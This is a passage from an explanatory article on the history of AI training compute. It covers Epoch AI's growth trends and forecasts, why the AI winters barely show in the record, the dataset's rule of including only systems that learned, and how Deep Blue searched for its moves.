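Epoch AI summarised these results as growth of four- to fivefold a year. Training compute for individual companies' top models fitted this reasonably well, growing about fivefold a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and sevenfold at Meta, though these estimates have wide uncertainty intervals.

The two rates for frontier models after 2018 differ only because one includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI prefers to leave them out. It considers them atypical of modern machine learning because most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data. It also thinks two systems should not determine the trend for the whole frontier.

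The second reason is more convincing than the first. Generating games was part of how these programs learned, so the operations belong in their training compute under the usual definition. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on language models, which makes the Go programs look less unusual than they did in 2024. But two systems from one company change the trend from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold, which makes it a poor description of what the other developers were doing.

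The effect of excluding the two programs also depends on the shape of the fitted line. The rates of 4.2 and 3.3 come from a line that bends in 2018. If the line can also jump to a different level, the recent growth rate is 4.8-fold without the programs and about 4.4-fold with them. Epoch AI describes the bend as the best fit when the programs are included, but the jump scores slightly better in its table. A jump makes sense because the Go programs raised the frontier in 2017 but are not evidence of how fast it grew afterwards.

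Growth at the frontier slowed around 2018 even when the Go programs are excluded. Epoch AI suggests that before then researchers had been using much less compute than they could have. Once they realised that larger networks gave better results, they could expand quickly with small clusters of GPUs. Beyond about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to build. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but it fits OpenAI's account of the jump from a few chips to a hundred.

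Training compute for language models grew much faster because they were small in 2017 compared with the largest systems in other fields, and they caught up by about 2020. The current dashboard counts from 2020 and shows growth of about fivefold a year. Counting from 2017 would give a higher rate because it would include the years of catching up.

### What analysts forecast from these rates

In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez expected that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a training run, and that physics would limit the efficiency of each chip. But they estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. They thought the trend could last several more years, and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop in the short term.

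The largest training run grew 1.5-fold between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020. If it had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown about 550-fold.

In January 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, projected the cost of training if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months. They concluded that the expense, the limited supply of chips and the engineering difficulties made this pace unsustainable, and that a slowdown might already have begun. They were right about the pace, since Epoch AI's later analysis found that growth in compute at the frontier had slowed around 2018.

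Compute still grew very quickly at the slower rate. We can test the published rates as forecasts by applying each one from the same starting point. In early 2022, the line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to large-scale models had reached 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

| Doubling time | Origin of the rate | Projection for September 2026 | Compared with the highest estimate, 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
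|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI, 2012–2018 | 5.9 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 63 times too high |
| 5.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale models | 6.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | About a third too low |
| 9.9 months | Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 25 times too low |
| 24 months | Lyzhov, 2018–2020, at its fastest | 3.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 240 times too low |

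The rate for regular-scale models gives the closest prediction, although it was not meant to describe the largest models. This supports Sevilla and colleagues' suspicion that the slower large-scale trend was partly noise. The highest estimate for 2026 is also uncertain. If it is off by a factor of 31, the bound for estimates that Epoch AI grades as speculative, the 9.9-month rate could still fit, but the first and last rates in the table could not.

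In 2024, Epoch AI tested its estimate of four- to fivefold growth a year by projecting forward from GPT-3. At that rate, the largest model would use between 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and between 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> by December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and Gemini Ultra 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, both within the projected ranges.

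This was an easier test than a real forecast, because the data behind the growth rate already included the two models. When Epoch AI used only systems from before GPT-3, it got 3.2-fold growth for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. For March 2023, these rates give a wide range, from about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which includes the correct answer.

Epoch AI also recommended four- to fivefold growth a year as a baseline for the future, before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups. Starting from Gemini Ultra, that would put the largest model of September 2026 at between 2.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> and 4.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The highest estimate for any model so far is two to four times lower, which implies slower growth of about 2.9-fold a year since the end of 2023. This gap is no larger than the uncertainty in the estimates for the two models, and a larger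 model may be among those without an estimate. The baseline has held up well as a rough guide.

Other forecasts concern the number of large models, because some governments regulate models by their training compute. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025) predicted in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed this threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from a similar projection that regulators would have to deal with many models or raise their thresholds over time.

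Anthropic had supported 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as a starting point for regulation in California, but since June 2026 it has recommended a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish explained that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> alone could miss some highly capable models. The forecasts assumed that leading models would rise further above any fixed threshold, but better algorithms have let some of them stay below 10<sup>26</sup>.

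## Do the AI winters show in the training-compute record?

Neither AI winter is visible in the training-compute record, but the early record is too sparse to show one. For the first winter, usually dated to 1974–1980, Epoch AI's table of notable models has compute estimates for only two systems, both built in Japan. For the second, 1987–1993, it has estimates for sixteen, and they show compute growing faster than usual.

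### OpenAI's claim and its footnotes

The claim that the winters hardly affected training compute comes from the 2019 addendum to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Girish Sastry and three colleagues. They contrasted the ups and downs of investment described in most histories of AI with the steady growth they found in the compute used by learning systems. Some copies of the page omit the text of two relevant footnotes.

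According to a footnote, the analysis covers only the cost of training models. It therefore excludes expert systems, which "attracted substantial investment" before 2012. This is a large exclusion for the second winter, which began when the market for expert systems collapsed.

In the other footnote, OpenAI said it thought compute had doubled steadily every two years because the available computing and researchers' willingness to spend were limited, though it found it hard to draw a strong conclusion from the data alone. It recommended the "False Start" section of an article by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which describes how little AI researchers' computers improved for decades.

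OpenAI's chart has no systems between the perceptron in 1959 and NETtalk in 1987. The first winter falls entirely within this gap, so the chart can't show what happened to training compute in the 1970s. It has at least three points for the second winter: NETtalk, the 1988 driving network ALVINN, and TD-Gammon, a 1992 program that learned backgammon by playing against itself.

### The systems in each winter

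Epoch AI's table is much fuller. It has 62 compute estimates for systems from before 2010 and also lists many systems without an estimate.

| Period | Systems listed | With a compute estimate | Lowest and highest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | 20 | 10 | 40 to 7.2 × 10<sup>8</sup> |
| 1974–1980 (first winter) | 2 | 2 | 5.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> to 2.7 × 10<sup>8</sup> |
| 1981–1986 | 8 | 3 | 3.2 × 10<sup>8</sup> to 6.7 × 10<sup>8</sup> |
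| 1987–1993 (second winter) | 25 | 16 | 5.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> to 1.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| 1994–1999 | 20 | 13 | 8.1 × 10<sup>7</sup> to 3.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> |

The two systems from the first winter are the Cognitron (1975) and the Neocognitron (1980), both vision networks by Kunihiko Fukushima of the Japanese broadcaster NHK. Cuts by American and British funders would not have affected this work directly. The table has no compute estimate for any American or British system between November 1966 and September 1983, so it contains no evidence about training compute in the countries where the first winter supposedly happened.

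The second winter is much better covered:

| Year | Systems with a compute estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 1987 | NETtalk, two versions (2.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> each); Translation-invariant MLP (1.8 × 10<sup>10</sup>) |
| 1988 | MLN-ASR, for speech (3.0 × 10<sup>8</sup>) |
| 1989 | Invariant image recognition (2.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>); vowel classification (7.5 × 10<sup>9</sup>); AT&T's two digit-reading networks (1.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> and 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) |
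| 1990 | NETtalk reimplementation (3.6 × 10<sup>10</sup>); Bankruptcy-NN (3.1 × 10<sup>9</sup>); SexNet compression (7.9 × 10<sup>10</sup>) |
| 1991 | Weight Decay (7.5 × 10<sup>10</sup>) |
| 1992 | TD-Gammon (1.8 × 10<sup>13</sup>); cancer drug mechanism prediction (5.3 × 10<sup>7</sup>) |
| 1993 | Siamese-TDNN (1.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>); ANN Eye Tracker (1.8 × 10<sup>10</sup>) |

The record for training compute rose about 640-fold between NETtalk in June 1987 and TD-Gammon in May 1992, doubling roughly every six months. If the TD-Gammon estimate is ten times too high, the record still doubled every ten months, twice as fast as the long-run trend.

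There is no sign of a delayed effect either. The median estimate for 1994–1999 is about 30 times the median for 1987–1993, while the long-run trend would have produced a 13-fold increase over the 6.5 years between the periods' midpoints.

### A long plateau from 1960 to 1987

The table shows a long pause in compute growth, but its dates do not match those of either winter. A perceptron from March 1960 used an estimated 7.2 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP, and no later system in the table exceeded that until NETtalk, 27 years later. At the pre-2010 rate that Sevilla and colleagues found, a doubling every 21.3 months, compute would have grown about 40,000-fold in that time.

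Errors in the old estimates cannot easily explain the plateau. Two systems from 1959 have estimates nearly as high as the 1960 perceptron's. Even if all three estimates were ten times too high, the record would have grown only about ninefold by the end of 1986, compared with the roughly 30,000-fold growth implied by the trend.

All five estimates between 1967 and the end of 1986 are also below the straight line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to the years before 2010. That line rises from 3 × 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP in 1952 to 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> in 2010.

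| System | Date | Estimate (FLOP) | Times below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitron | September 1975 | 5.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 60 |
| Neocognitron | April 1980 | 2.7 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 7 |
| ASE+ACE | September 1983 | 3.2 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 22 |
| Distributed representation NN | August 1986 | 3.9 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 55 |
| Back-propagation | October 1986 | 6.7 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 35 |

The first winter is a weak explanation for this plateau, which began 14 years before the winter did and includes three systems, out of five, from the boom of the 1980s. The two 1986 systems were also small demonstrations of a learning method, so their low compute may reflect the choice of problem more than a lack of money or machines. NETtalk, which came eight months after the last of them, was back on the trend line.

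A trend line through record-setting systems would hide a plateau like this, because 27 years without progress would appear only as a wide gap between two points.

### How large a mark a winter would leave

Suppose that training compute had been doubling every 21.3 months and then stopped growing for six years. In those 72 months it would normally have doubled 3.4 times, a tenfold increase. If growth then resumed at the old rate, every later system would use about a tenth of the compute predicted by the original trend. OpenAI aimed for its pre-2012 estimates to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude, so the effect of the halt would be about as large as the acceptable error in one data point.

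A complete halt is also an extreme assumption, because computers kept getting cheaper during both winters. If the computing a dollar could buy doubled as fast as the trend, spending on each training run would have to fall by about a third every year, to a tenth of its original level, to keep compute constant.

If funding later recovered, the effect would be temporary, because researchers could buy the better hardware that had appeared in the meantime and return to the earlier trend. The only trace would be a dip among systems trained during the winter itself, and the record has just two systems from the first winter.

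More accurate estimates would help only a little, because compute varied so much between projects from the same year that a tenfold drop in the typical amount would be hard to find. TD-Gammon and the cancer drug network came out five months apart in 1992, but TD-Gammon used about 340,000 times as much compute.

### What a straight line can detect

Sevilla and colleagues fitted their pre-2010 line to 19 systems covering 58 years. Publication date accounts for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, so the fit is good enough to estimate the average growth rate.

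A good fit of this kind is weak evidence that growth was steady, because a straight line has only one slope, which averages in any pauses. The published average is consistent with compute that doubled every 21.3 months without a break, but also with compute that doubled every 16.9 months except during two six-year winters, when it did not grow at all. Both histories give the same total growth over the 58 years.

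The points are too scattered for their distances from the line to reveal a pause. If the 19 systems were spread evenly over the period, the 77% figure would imply that a typical system was about 1.5 orders of magnitude from the line, a factor of 35. If the fitted line were allowed to drop to a lower level in 1980, the estimated size of the drop would have a margin of error of about three orders of magnitude either way, so growth would have to stop for nearly 18 years before the drop stood out from the scatter. A six-year halt would cause a tenfold drop, which would take about 150 evenly spread systems to detect.

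Epoch AI's 62 estimates are still well short of that number, and nearly half of them are from 1987–1999. They are enough to rule out a collapse in the training compute of prominent learning systems during the second winter, but not to show whether the first winter had an effect of ordinary size.

### Why training compute might have kept growing

One explanation is that the winters reduced the number of projects without affecting the largest ones. Data from the second winter offer some support for the claim about the largest projects. The four largest training runs in Epoch AI's table for 1987–1993 all came from AT&T or IBM. Falling sales of expert systems and cuts in government grants would have had little direct effect on research these companies paid for themselves.

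However, the number of learning systems did not fall in the second winter. The table lists 25 for 1987–1993, compared with eight for the six years before. Better coverage may explain some of this increase, since Epoch AI draws on conference proceedings, literature reviews and suggestions from individuals, and does not claim its list is complete.

Epoch AI lists ten systems from the 1960s, two from the 1970s and twenty from the 1980s. AI as a whole was growing in the 1970s, so the drop is not good evidence of the first winter. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, according to Haigh's 2023 column in Communications of the ACM. But few AI researchers in that decade built learning systems that made it into the table.

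Cheaper hardware is another possible explanation, and it fits the second winter fairly well. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between neural networks and other approaches to AI, describes how falling prices in the 1980s gave powerful computers to researchers whom the big funding programmes had shut out. Le Cun's group, for example, trained its 1989 digit reader in three days on a workstation. But hardware also became much cheaper between 1960 and 1986, when the record for training compute did not rise. Cheap computing made larger training runs possible, but researchers still needed a reason to attempt them and a method that could use the extra compute.

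The way analysts choose systems could also hide a winter. A system usually enters the dataset because it set a performance record, collected more than 1,000 citations or became historically important. A project that lost its funding would probably never have produced a paper, and a small project that did might have attracted few citations. The dataset therefore favors finished projects that later researchers considered important. The Neocognitron, for instance, owes much of its fame to its role as a forerunner of the vision networks that succeeded decades later.

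Sevilla and colleagues expect the missing papers to involve mostly small experiments, and note that such papers are harder to find when they are several decades old. If the same proportion were missing from every period, adding them would lower the whole trend line without changing its slope. A winter could have broken that assumption by producing an unusually large number of small or abandoned projects. The size of the resulting bias is unknown. Measuring it would require a sample that does not depend on later fame, such as every learning paper published in one journal from 1965 to 2000.

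The best-supported explanation is that neural networks, which make up most of the early record, had their own slumps. According to Cardon and colleagues, the first began in the late 1960s. Most AI funding was then going to symbolic AI, which tries to produce intelligence by manipulating symbols under explicit rules. From 1964 to 1974, a small group of researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI funding from ARPA (now DARPA) and the US Air Force, and had access to scarce large computers.

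In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book arguing that simple neural networks could not compute some basic functions. Frank Rosenblatt, who had invented the perceptron, died in 1971, and funders cut off support for neural networks. This research had little funding left by 1974, when the first AI winter is supposed to have started.

Neural network research then recovered in the years before symbolic AI declined. A 1979 meeting in California brought together researchers interested in reviving it, and in 1986 several of them published an effective way to train networks with more than one layer. The second AI winter began the following year. Unlike the dates of the AI winters, this sequence explains both the low compute of the 1970s and the rapid growth after 1987.

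The next slump for neural networks came after the second AI winter. Cardon and colleagues date it to 1995–2007, when institutional support was rare and conferences rejected papers on neural networks. A computer vision researcher told them that people in the field "went through a colossal winter". Other learning methods, which worked very well on small datasets, had become more popular.

Epoch AI's table shows signs of this slump, though the dates match only loosely. A neural network set a record of 6.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP in November 2000, and no other neural network exceeded it until September 2010. The long-run trend would have produced about 46-fold growth over that period. Two language models raised the overall record in 2007, but they relied on counts of word sequences instead of neural networks. However, the neural network that set the 2000 record appeared in the middle of the supposed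 slump, and it used about 200 times as much compute as any system before 1999.

That record also depends on a single estimate. The figures for the same university's neural language models from 2003 are much lower, the higher being 1.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP. The largest neural network of 2009 used only 2.5 times that much compute, while growth on trend would have given about 13 times. The slowdown therefore appears even without the doubtful estimate, but the evidence for it comes from only a handful of systems.

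## Which AI systems does the training-compute record leave out?

The training-compute record leaves out AI systems that did not learn, including many of the best-known programs of the 1970s and 1980s. It is also missing many early systems that did learn, especially those that were not neural networks. More research could add these, but the dataset's rules exclude systems that did not learn, such as expert systems.

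### The rules for inclusion

Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of the database's documentation, sets three conditions for including a system. There must be "reliable documentation" that the system exists and is relevant to machine learning. The system must have a learning component and "cannot be a non-learned algorithm". Its developers must also have trained it, so a theoretical description without experimental results does not qualify.

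In the page's examples, Marvin Minsky's SNARC, an analogue learning machine from the early 1950s, qualifies even though it has no paper of its own, because other sources confirm that it existed. Minsky's theoretical work on the same kind of machine does not qualify, because it reports no trained model. XCON, the expert system that configured DEC's computers, is well documented but does not qualify because it has no learning component.

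Epoch AI also marks some models as notable, and most historical charts show only these. The tests have changed over time:

| Version | Citations needed | Other ways to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 study | More than 1,000 | Historical importance, an important advance in performance, or use in a notable setting |
| Database guide, early 2024 | More than 1,000 | Record performance on a recognised benchmark, historical relevance, or significant use |
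| Documentation, June 2026 | More than 5,000 | Record performance, historical significance, over a million monthly users, high training cost, or the judgement of Epoch AI's staff |

The middle row comes from Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*. It is unclear when the citation threshold rose. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes three updates in 2024 and 2025 without mentioning the change, and in July 2026 the database's main page still gave the threshold as 1,000.

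Early systems can qualify as notable mostly through citations, historical significance or the judgement of Epoch AI's staff. Hardly any had a million monthly users, recognised benchmarks were rare, and a training run now has to cost at least $1 million in 2023 dollars to count as expensive. Epoch AI accepts citations in later notable models as evidence of historical significance, but those later models are all learned systems, so this favours precursors of today's methods over approaches that nobody continued.

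### Coverage and known biases

In June 2026 the database had 3,545 models, including 215 from before 2010 and 3,306 from after. That is fewer than four a year for the six decades before 2010 and about 200 a year since. Epoch AI describes its coverage of the early period as "quite sparse", particularly outside deep learning. It took the early entries mainly from textbooks and reviews, and did not search the old literature systematically.

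Sevilla and colleagues name three selection biases in their 2022 dataset, which favours systems that appeared in academic publications, were described in English, or are considered notable. They don't say which way the academic bias skews the data, though they note that less information is available about closed commercial systems. They expect the language bias to be small because most research is in English. That reasoning is weaker for the 1960s, when Soviet scientists published mostly in Russian.

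The bias towards notable systems is the only one with a stated direction. Sevilla and colleagues say it lengthens their doubling times, which makes growth look slower than it was. This makes sense for recent years, because the largest and most cited models seemed to grow more slowly than the rest.

For the years before 2010, their reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. Small, little-cited experiments are harder to find from earlier decades, so a larger sample would add more of them near the end of the period than near the beginning, flattening the trend line. If so, the published doubling time of 21.3 months is slightly too short.

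Sevilla and colleagues also removed five of the 123 systems that used unusually little compute for their time. They note that systems like these often came from relatively new areas of research, such as poker. They kept systems with unusually high compute because they wanted to study the models at the frontier.

None of these biases concerns AI without learning, which was outside the subject of the study.

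### What AI consisted of from 1960 to 1995

Applying the learning rule to the main kinds of AI from this period gives the following results:

| Kind of system | Example | Source of its behaviour | Meets the learning rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | MYCIN, XCON | Rules based on interviews with specialists | No |
| Theorem provers | Otter | Rules of logic and a search for a proof | No |
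| Planners | STRIPS | Hand-written descriptions of actions, and search | No |
| Chess programs | Belle | Search, with hand-written scoring of positions | Usually not |
| Learning game programs | Samuel's checkers program, TD-Gammon | Experience of play, usually with some search | Yes |
| Knowledge-based speech recognition | Hearsay-II | Mainly hand-written knowledge of sounds and language | Usually not |
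| Statistical speech recognition | IBM's system of the 1970s | Probabilities estimated from recorded speech | Yes |
| Neural networks | NETtalk | Weights adjusted on examples | Yes |

An expert system stores its knowledge as a list of if-then rules, separate from the inference engine, the program that works out which rules apply to the case at hand. Senator's examples include PROSPECTOR, which looked for metal deposits, DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemicals, and MYCIN, which diagnosed illnesses. At the 1983 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, 19 applications appeared in the Expert Systems category.

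Theorem provers and planners have no training run to measure. They do nearly all their computing while working on a problem, and a hard problem can require a great deal of it. Otter, a theorem prover from the late 1980s, started with a set of assumptions and derived consequences until it found a proof or ran out of time. STRIPS, a planner built around 1970 for a mobile robot, stored the conditions and effects of each possible action and searched for a sequence that would reach the goal.

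### Why hand-written knowledge counts as zero

In the 1970s, MYCIN's developers at Stanford wrote several hundred rules with the help of physicians. The physicians also supplied a number for each rule to show how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. Since no procedure fitted these numbers to data, MYCIN's training compute is zero.

If the developers had instead estimated the numbers for 500 rules from 1,000 patient records, checking every rule against every record would have taken 500,000 checks. At ten operations per check, training would have taken 5 million operations, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for the Cognitron, a Japanese vision network from 1975. The program could have given much the same advice, but it would have qualified as a learned system.

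A training-compute figure of zero leaves out the work that went into producing the knowledge. Specialists and programmers spent years on it, and they used computers to test their rules on sample cases. When a test went wrong, a person changed the rule, much as a training procedure changes a weight after an error.

Even if Epoch AI listed such systems, its usual chart could not show them. A logarithmic axis never reaches zero, because each step down only divides the value by ten. Analysts also could not include these systems in a trend line, which they fit to the logarithm of compute, because zero has no logarithm. They could replace zero with a small number, but the choice would be arbitrary and would affect the slope of the line. Using 0.001 instead of 1, for example, would place an expert system three orders of magnitude lower.

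A separate strip below the axis could show systems with zero training compute. Without one, a gap in the chart can mean that nobody built any AI systems, that the systems did not learn, or that they learned but nobody has estimated their compute. Epoch AI's interactive chart shows only models with an estimate for the quantity on display.

### Borderline cases

Many programs combined learning with hand-written knowledge or search. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, begun in the 1950s, used all three. Samuel listed features of a position that might matter, such as the number of pieces on each side. The program gave each feature a weight, as the chess programs in the earlier example did. It adjusted the weights by playing against a copy of itself and chose moves by looking several moves ahead.

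Samuel's checkers program had adjustable weights, which are enough to make it a learned system, and Sevilla and colleagues cite his 1959 paper. But its training compute leaves out the search it performed in matches against people. Its most famous result came in such a match, when it beat Robert Nealey in 1962. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, people later exaggerated this single win, creating the false impression that checkers was solved.

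Backgammon shows the effect of the rule especially clearly, because three strong programs got their knowledge in different ways. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes them:

- **BKG**, which Hans Berliner developed in the 1970s, used a hand-designed method of scoring positions. It won a short match against the world champion in 1979, but has no training compute.
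- **Neurogammon** was a neural network that Tesauro trained on recorded games between experts. It won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad and meets the learning rule.
- **TD-Gammon** was a neural network that learned by playing against itself, and it came close to the level of the best human players. It also meets the learning rule.

TD-Gammon estimated the result of the game from each position. After every move, the training procedure adjusted the network's weights to bring its previous estimate closer to the new one. At the end of the game, the procedure used the actual result in place of a new estimate. The network started with random weights, so the first games were very long and very badly played, but it learned basic tactics within a few thousand games.

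In one experiment, the network received only the positions of the pieces and played 200,000 training games, which brought it to about Neurogammon's level. Each dice roll allows about 20 legal moves, and the network scored the position after each one before choosing. If a game lasted 55 moves, as is typical for human players, the network scored about 220 million positions during training and learned directly from about 11 million. As with AlphaGo Zero, all this scoring counts towards training compute.

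TD-Gammon also relied on parts that were not learned. It surpassed earlier programs only after Tesauro added hand-designed features from Neurogammon, and it used a formula from the 1970s to decide when to double the stakes. Version 2.0 also searched two moves deep, which requires examining about 8,400 positions per decision if the program considers every reply to every move.

Tesauro contrasted TD-Gammon, which used massive computing power for training before play, with chess programs, which used it for deep searches during play. This was partly because backgammon has several hundred continuations at each turn, counting every possible dice roll, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. Deep search in backgammon was therefore impractical even on the fastest supercomputers. As a result, the training-compute record includes a landmark in backgammon but omits most of the work on chess.

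Search programs with a few automatically tuned weights are harder to classify. Suppose a programmer uses 120,000 operations to fit a simple chess program's three weights to finished games, as in the earlier example. If the program then spends four million operations searching for each move, it uses 160 million in a 40-move game, more than 1,300 times its training compute. Under the rule, the program would be included, with its training compute listed as 120,000 operations. If the programmer had set the same weights by hand, the program would play identically but be excluded.

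The rule depends only on whether a program learned, so it does not distinguish a system that was tuned a little from one built mainly by learning. Analysts also have to decide whether the learning was important enough to list the system. Sevilla and colleagues cite papers on Samuel's program and TD-Gammon, but none on Deep Blue.

Some systems learn without significant training compute. Case-based reasoning, which Senator says dominated the association's 1990 conference, solves a new problem by finding similar past ones. Adding a case changes what the system will do, so the system arguably learns from experience. But storing a case takes almost no arithmetic, and most of the computation happens later, when the system looks for a match.

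Other programs do a lot of computing in advance without learning. Chinook, a leading checkers program of the 1990s, had tables of perfect play for positions with few pieces left. Its developers computed the tables by working backwards from positions where the game was over. As with training, they did this work once and the program used the results many times. But the tables were derived from the rules of checkers, not from examples or experience, so computing them would probably not count as learning.

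The early record omits important examples of statistical speech recognition, which clearly qualifies under the rule. In the 1970s Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM built a recogniser that estimated the probabilities of sounds and word sequences from recorded speech and text. The system learned from data, though it was not a neural network. Yet Epoch AI's table of notable models lists only two systems for 1974–1980, both of them Fukushima's vision networks. Adding IBM's work would require no change to the rules and would provide some evidence about American training compute during the supposed first AI winter.

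### From machine learning to the history of AI

It is reasonable to limit the record to learned systems. A training run has a beginning and an end, so analysts can total its compute. A search program's total keeps growing for as long as people use it, so a popular chess program would eventually overtake a better one that played only a few matches. The human effort behind an expert system has no natural conversion into arithmetic operations. If one series mixed these quantities, its entries would not be comparable.

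Sevilla and colleagues also called their paper a study of "machine learning" and their data a set of "milestone Machine Learning systems", so it would be unfair to criticise them for leaving out expert systems.

OpenAI's wording was looser. In the version of its analysis titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2019 addendum refers to the compute used by "learning systems" when discussing AI winters, but elsewhere to two eras of "training AI systems". Epoch AI now calls its collection *Data on AI Models* (2025) and recommends it for research on "the history and future of artificial intelligence", although the same page describes the contents as machine learning models.

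Popular accounts often drop the distinction. Visual Capitalist presented the 2022 study's figures as a history of "AI computation". The World Economic Forum (2024) wrote that the "computational power of AI" had doubled roughly every 20 months until recent years, and that AI was now "getting twice as powerful every six months". The 20-month figure describes training compute for selected learned systems. The second statement also equates twice the compute with twice the ability, which does not follow.

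Epoch AI's table includes only systems that learned, and the earliest is Theseus, the maze-solving mouse Claude Shannon built in 1950. In 2022 the World Economic Forum called Theseus the first AI system, but the table does not show that. William Grey Walter had built robots in Britain that moved towards light a year or two before Theseus. Even if they counted as AI, the table would leave them out because they did not learn.

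One widely shared chart of training compute, by Charlie Giattino, Edouard Mathieu and Max Roser of Our World in Data, is titled "The rise of artificial intelligence over the last 8 decades". Phillips Library's *History of AI and Neural Networks*, a guide for university students, includes the chart under "History of AI". Our World in Data's current page has the more careful title "Notable AI models" and describes Epoch AI as tracking machine learning models.

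The same change of subject can affect explanations of progress. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, Henshall's article for TIME magazine, names compute, data and algorithms as the three drivers of progress, as OpenAI does. It attributes much of the progress of the last 70 years to researchers who trained systems with more of these inputs or found ways to need less of them. That is a reasonable account of learned systems, but expert systems improved when people wrote better rules, and many chess programs improved when they searched faster.

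Using "AI" and "machine learning" interchangeably causes little trouble for the 2020s, when nearly all prominent AI systems use machine learning, but it is much more misleading for the 1980s. Senator puts commercial investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 alone, and none of that work appears in Epoch AI's table.

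## How much computing did Deep Blue and other search programs use?

Deep Blue examined close to 40 billion chess positions for each move it played against Garry Kasparov in 1997. An ordinary computer would have needed up to 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> instructions to do the same work. That is about eight times the compute that Sevilla and colleagues' trend line gives for a whole training run in 2010. The entire match would have taken roughly 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> instructions, close to the compute used to train AlexNet fifteen years later. These figures depend heavily on how one converts the work of Deep Blue's special chess chips into ordinary instructions.

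### How Deep Blue chose a move

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, explains its method in an article in IEEE Micro, Hsu (1999). Like the searching chess program in the earlier example, Deep Blue followed a plan that Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program works back from the positions it has scored, using a rule called minimax. A position in which the program is to move is worth as much as the best position that can follow, while one in which the opponent is to move is worth only as much as the worst for the program, because a good opponent would choose that one.

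Alpha-beta pruning gives the same result with much less work. Suppose the program has found that move A scores 3 against the best reply. It then tries move B, and the first reply it examines brings the score down to 1. Move B can't be worth more than 1, so the program drops it without looking at the other replies. The program saves the most work when it tries strong moves first, and saves none if it always tries the worst moves first.

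With 35 legal moves in each position, looking ahead 12 plies (a ply is a move by one player) means examining 35<sup>12</sup> positions, or 3.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. That would have taken Deep Blue more than 500 years. In the best case, alpha-beta pruning cuts the number to about 2 × 35<sup>6</sup>, or 3.7 billion, which Deep Blue could examine in 18 seconds. It examined about ten times as many, because no program orders its moves perfectly and Deep Blue looked further ahead in some places. Its ordinary search reached about 12 plies, but it followed forcing lines, in which one side has few sensible replies, to about 40.

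At the end of each line, the machine also played out any captures still available. A program that stopped halfway through an exchange of queens would count one side as a queen ahead. In an early measurement that Hsu cites, this extra step was worth as much as searching four plies deeper.

Deep Blue split the work between 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chess chips, with up to 16 chips for each processor. In a 12-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies, which led to about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched the next four plies, which led to about a million. The chips searched the last four plies and the captures that followed. The processors therefore handled eight of the 12 plies but less than 1% of the positions.

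Each chip scored positions with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up features of the position. A fast evaluation took one clock cycle and covered the main terms, such as the value of each piece on its square. A slow evaluation took 11 cycles and covered finer points such as the king's safety, weak pawns and trapped pieces. If one side was a queen ahead, those finer points rarely mattered, so the chip usually skipped them. About 15% of positions needed the slow evaluation.

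### Hand-set and fitted weights

Each feature had a weight that the team could change in software, as it did between games of the 1997 match. The team set most of the weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters, and tuned only a few automatically.

Deep Thought, the team's earlier machine, made more use of automatic tuning. In 1988 the team wrote a program that compared the moves Deep Thought rated highest with those the winners played in 868 grandmaster games. When the moves differed, the program adjusted about 100 weights to reduce the mismatch, using least squares, a standard method for fitting a formula to data. Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning* traces the idea to the second version of Arthur Samuel's checkers program in 1967.

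Tuning made Deep Thought play slightly better. The best weights usually came after 10 to 15 rounds of fitting. Further rounds increased the program's agreement with grandmasters without improving its play.

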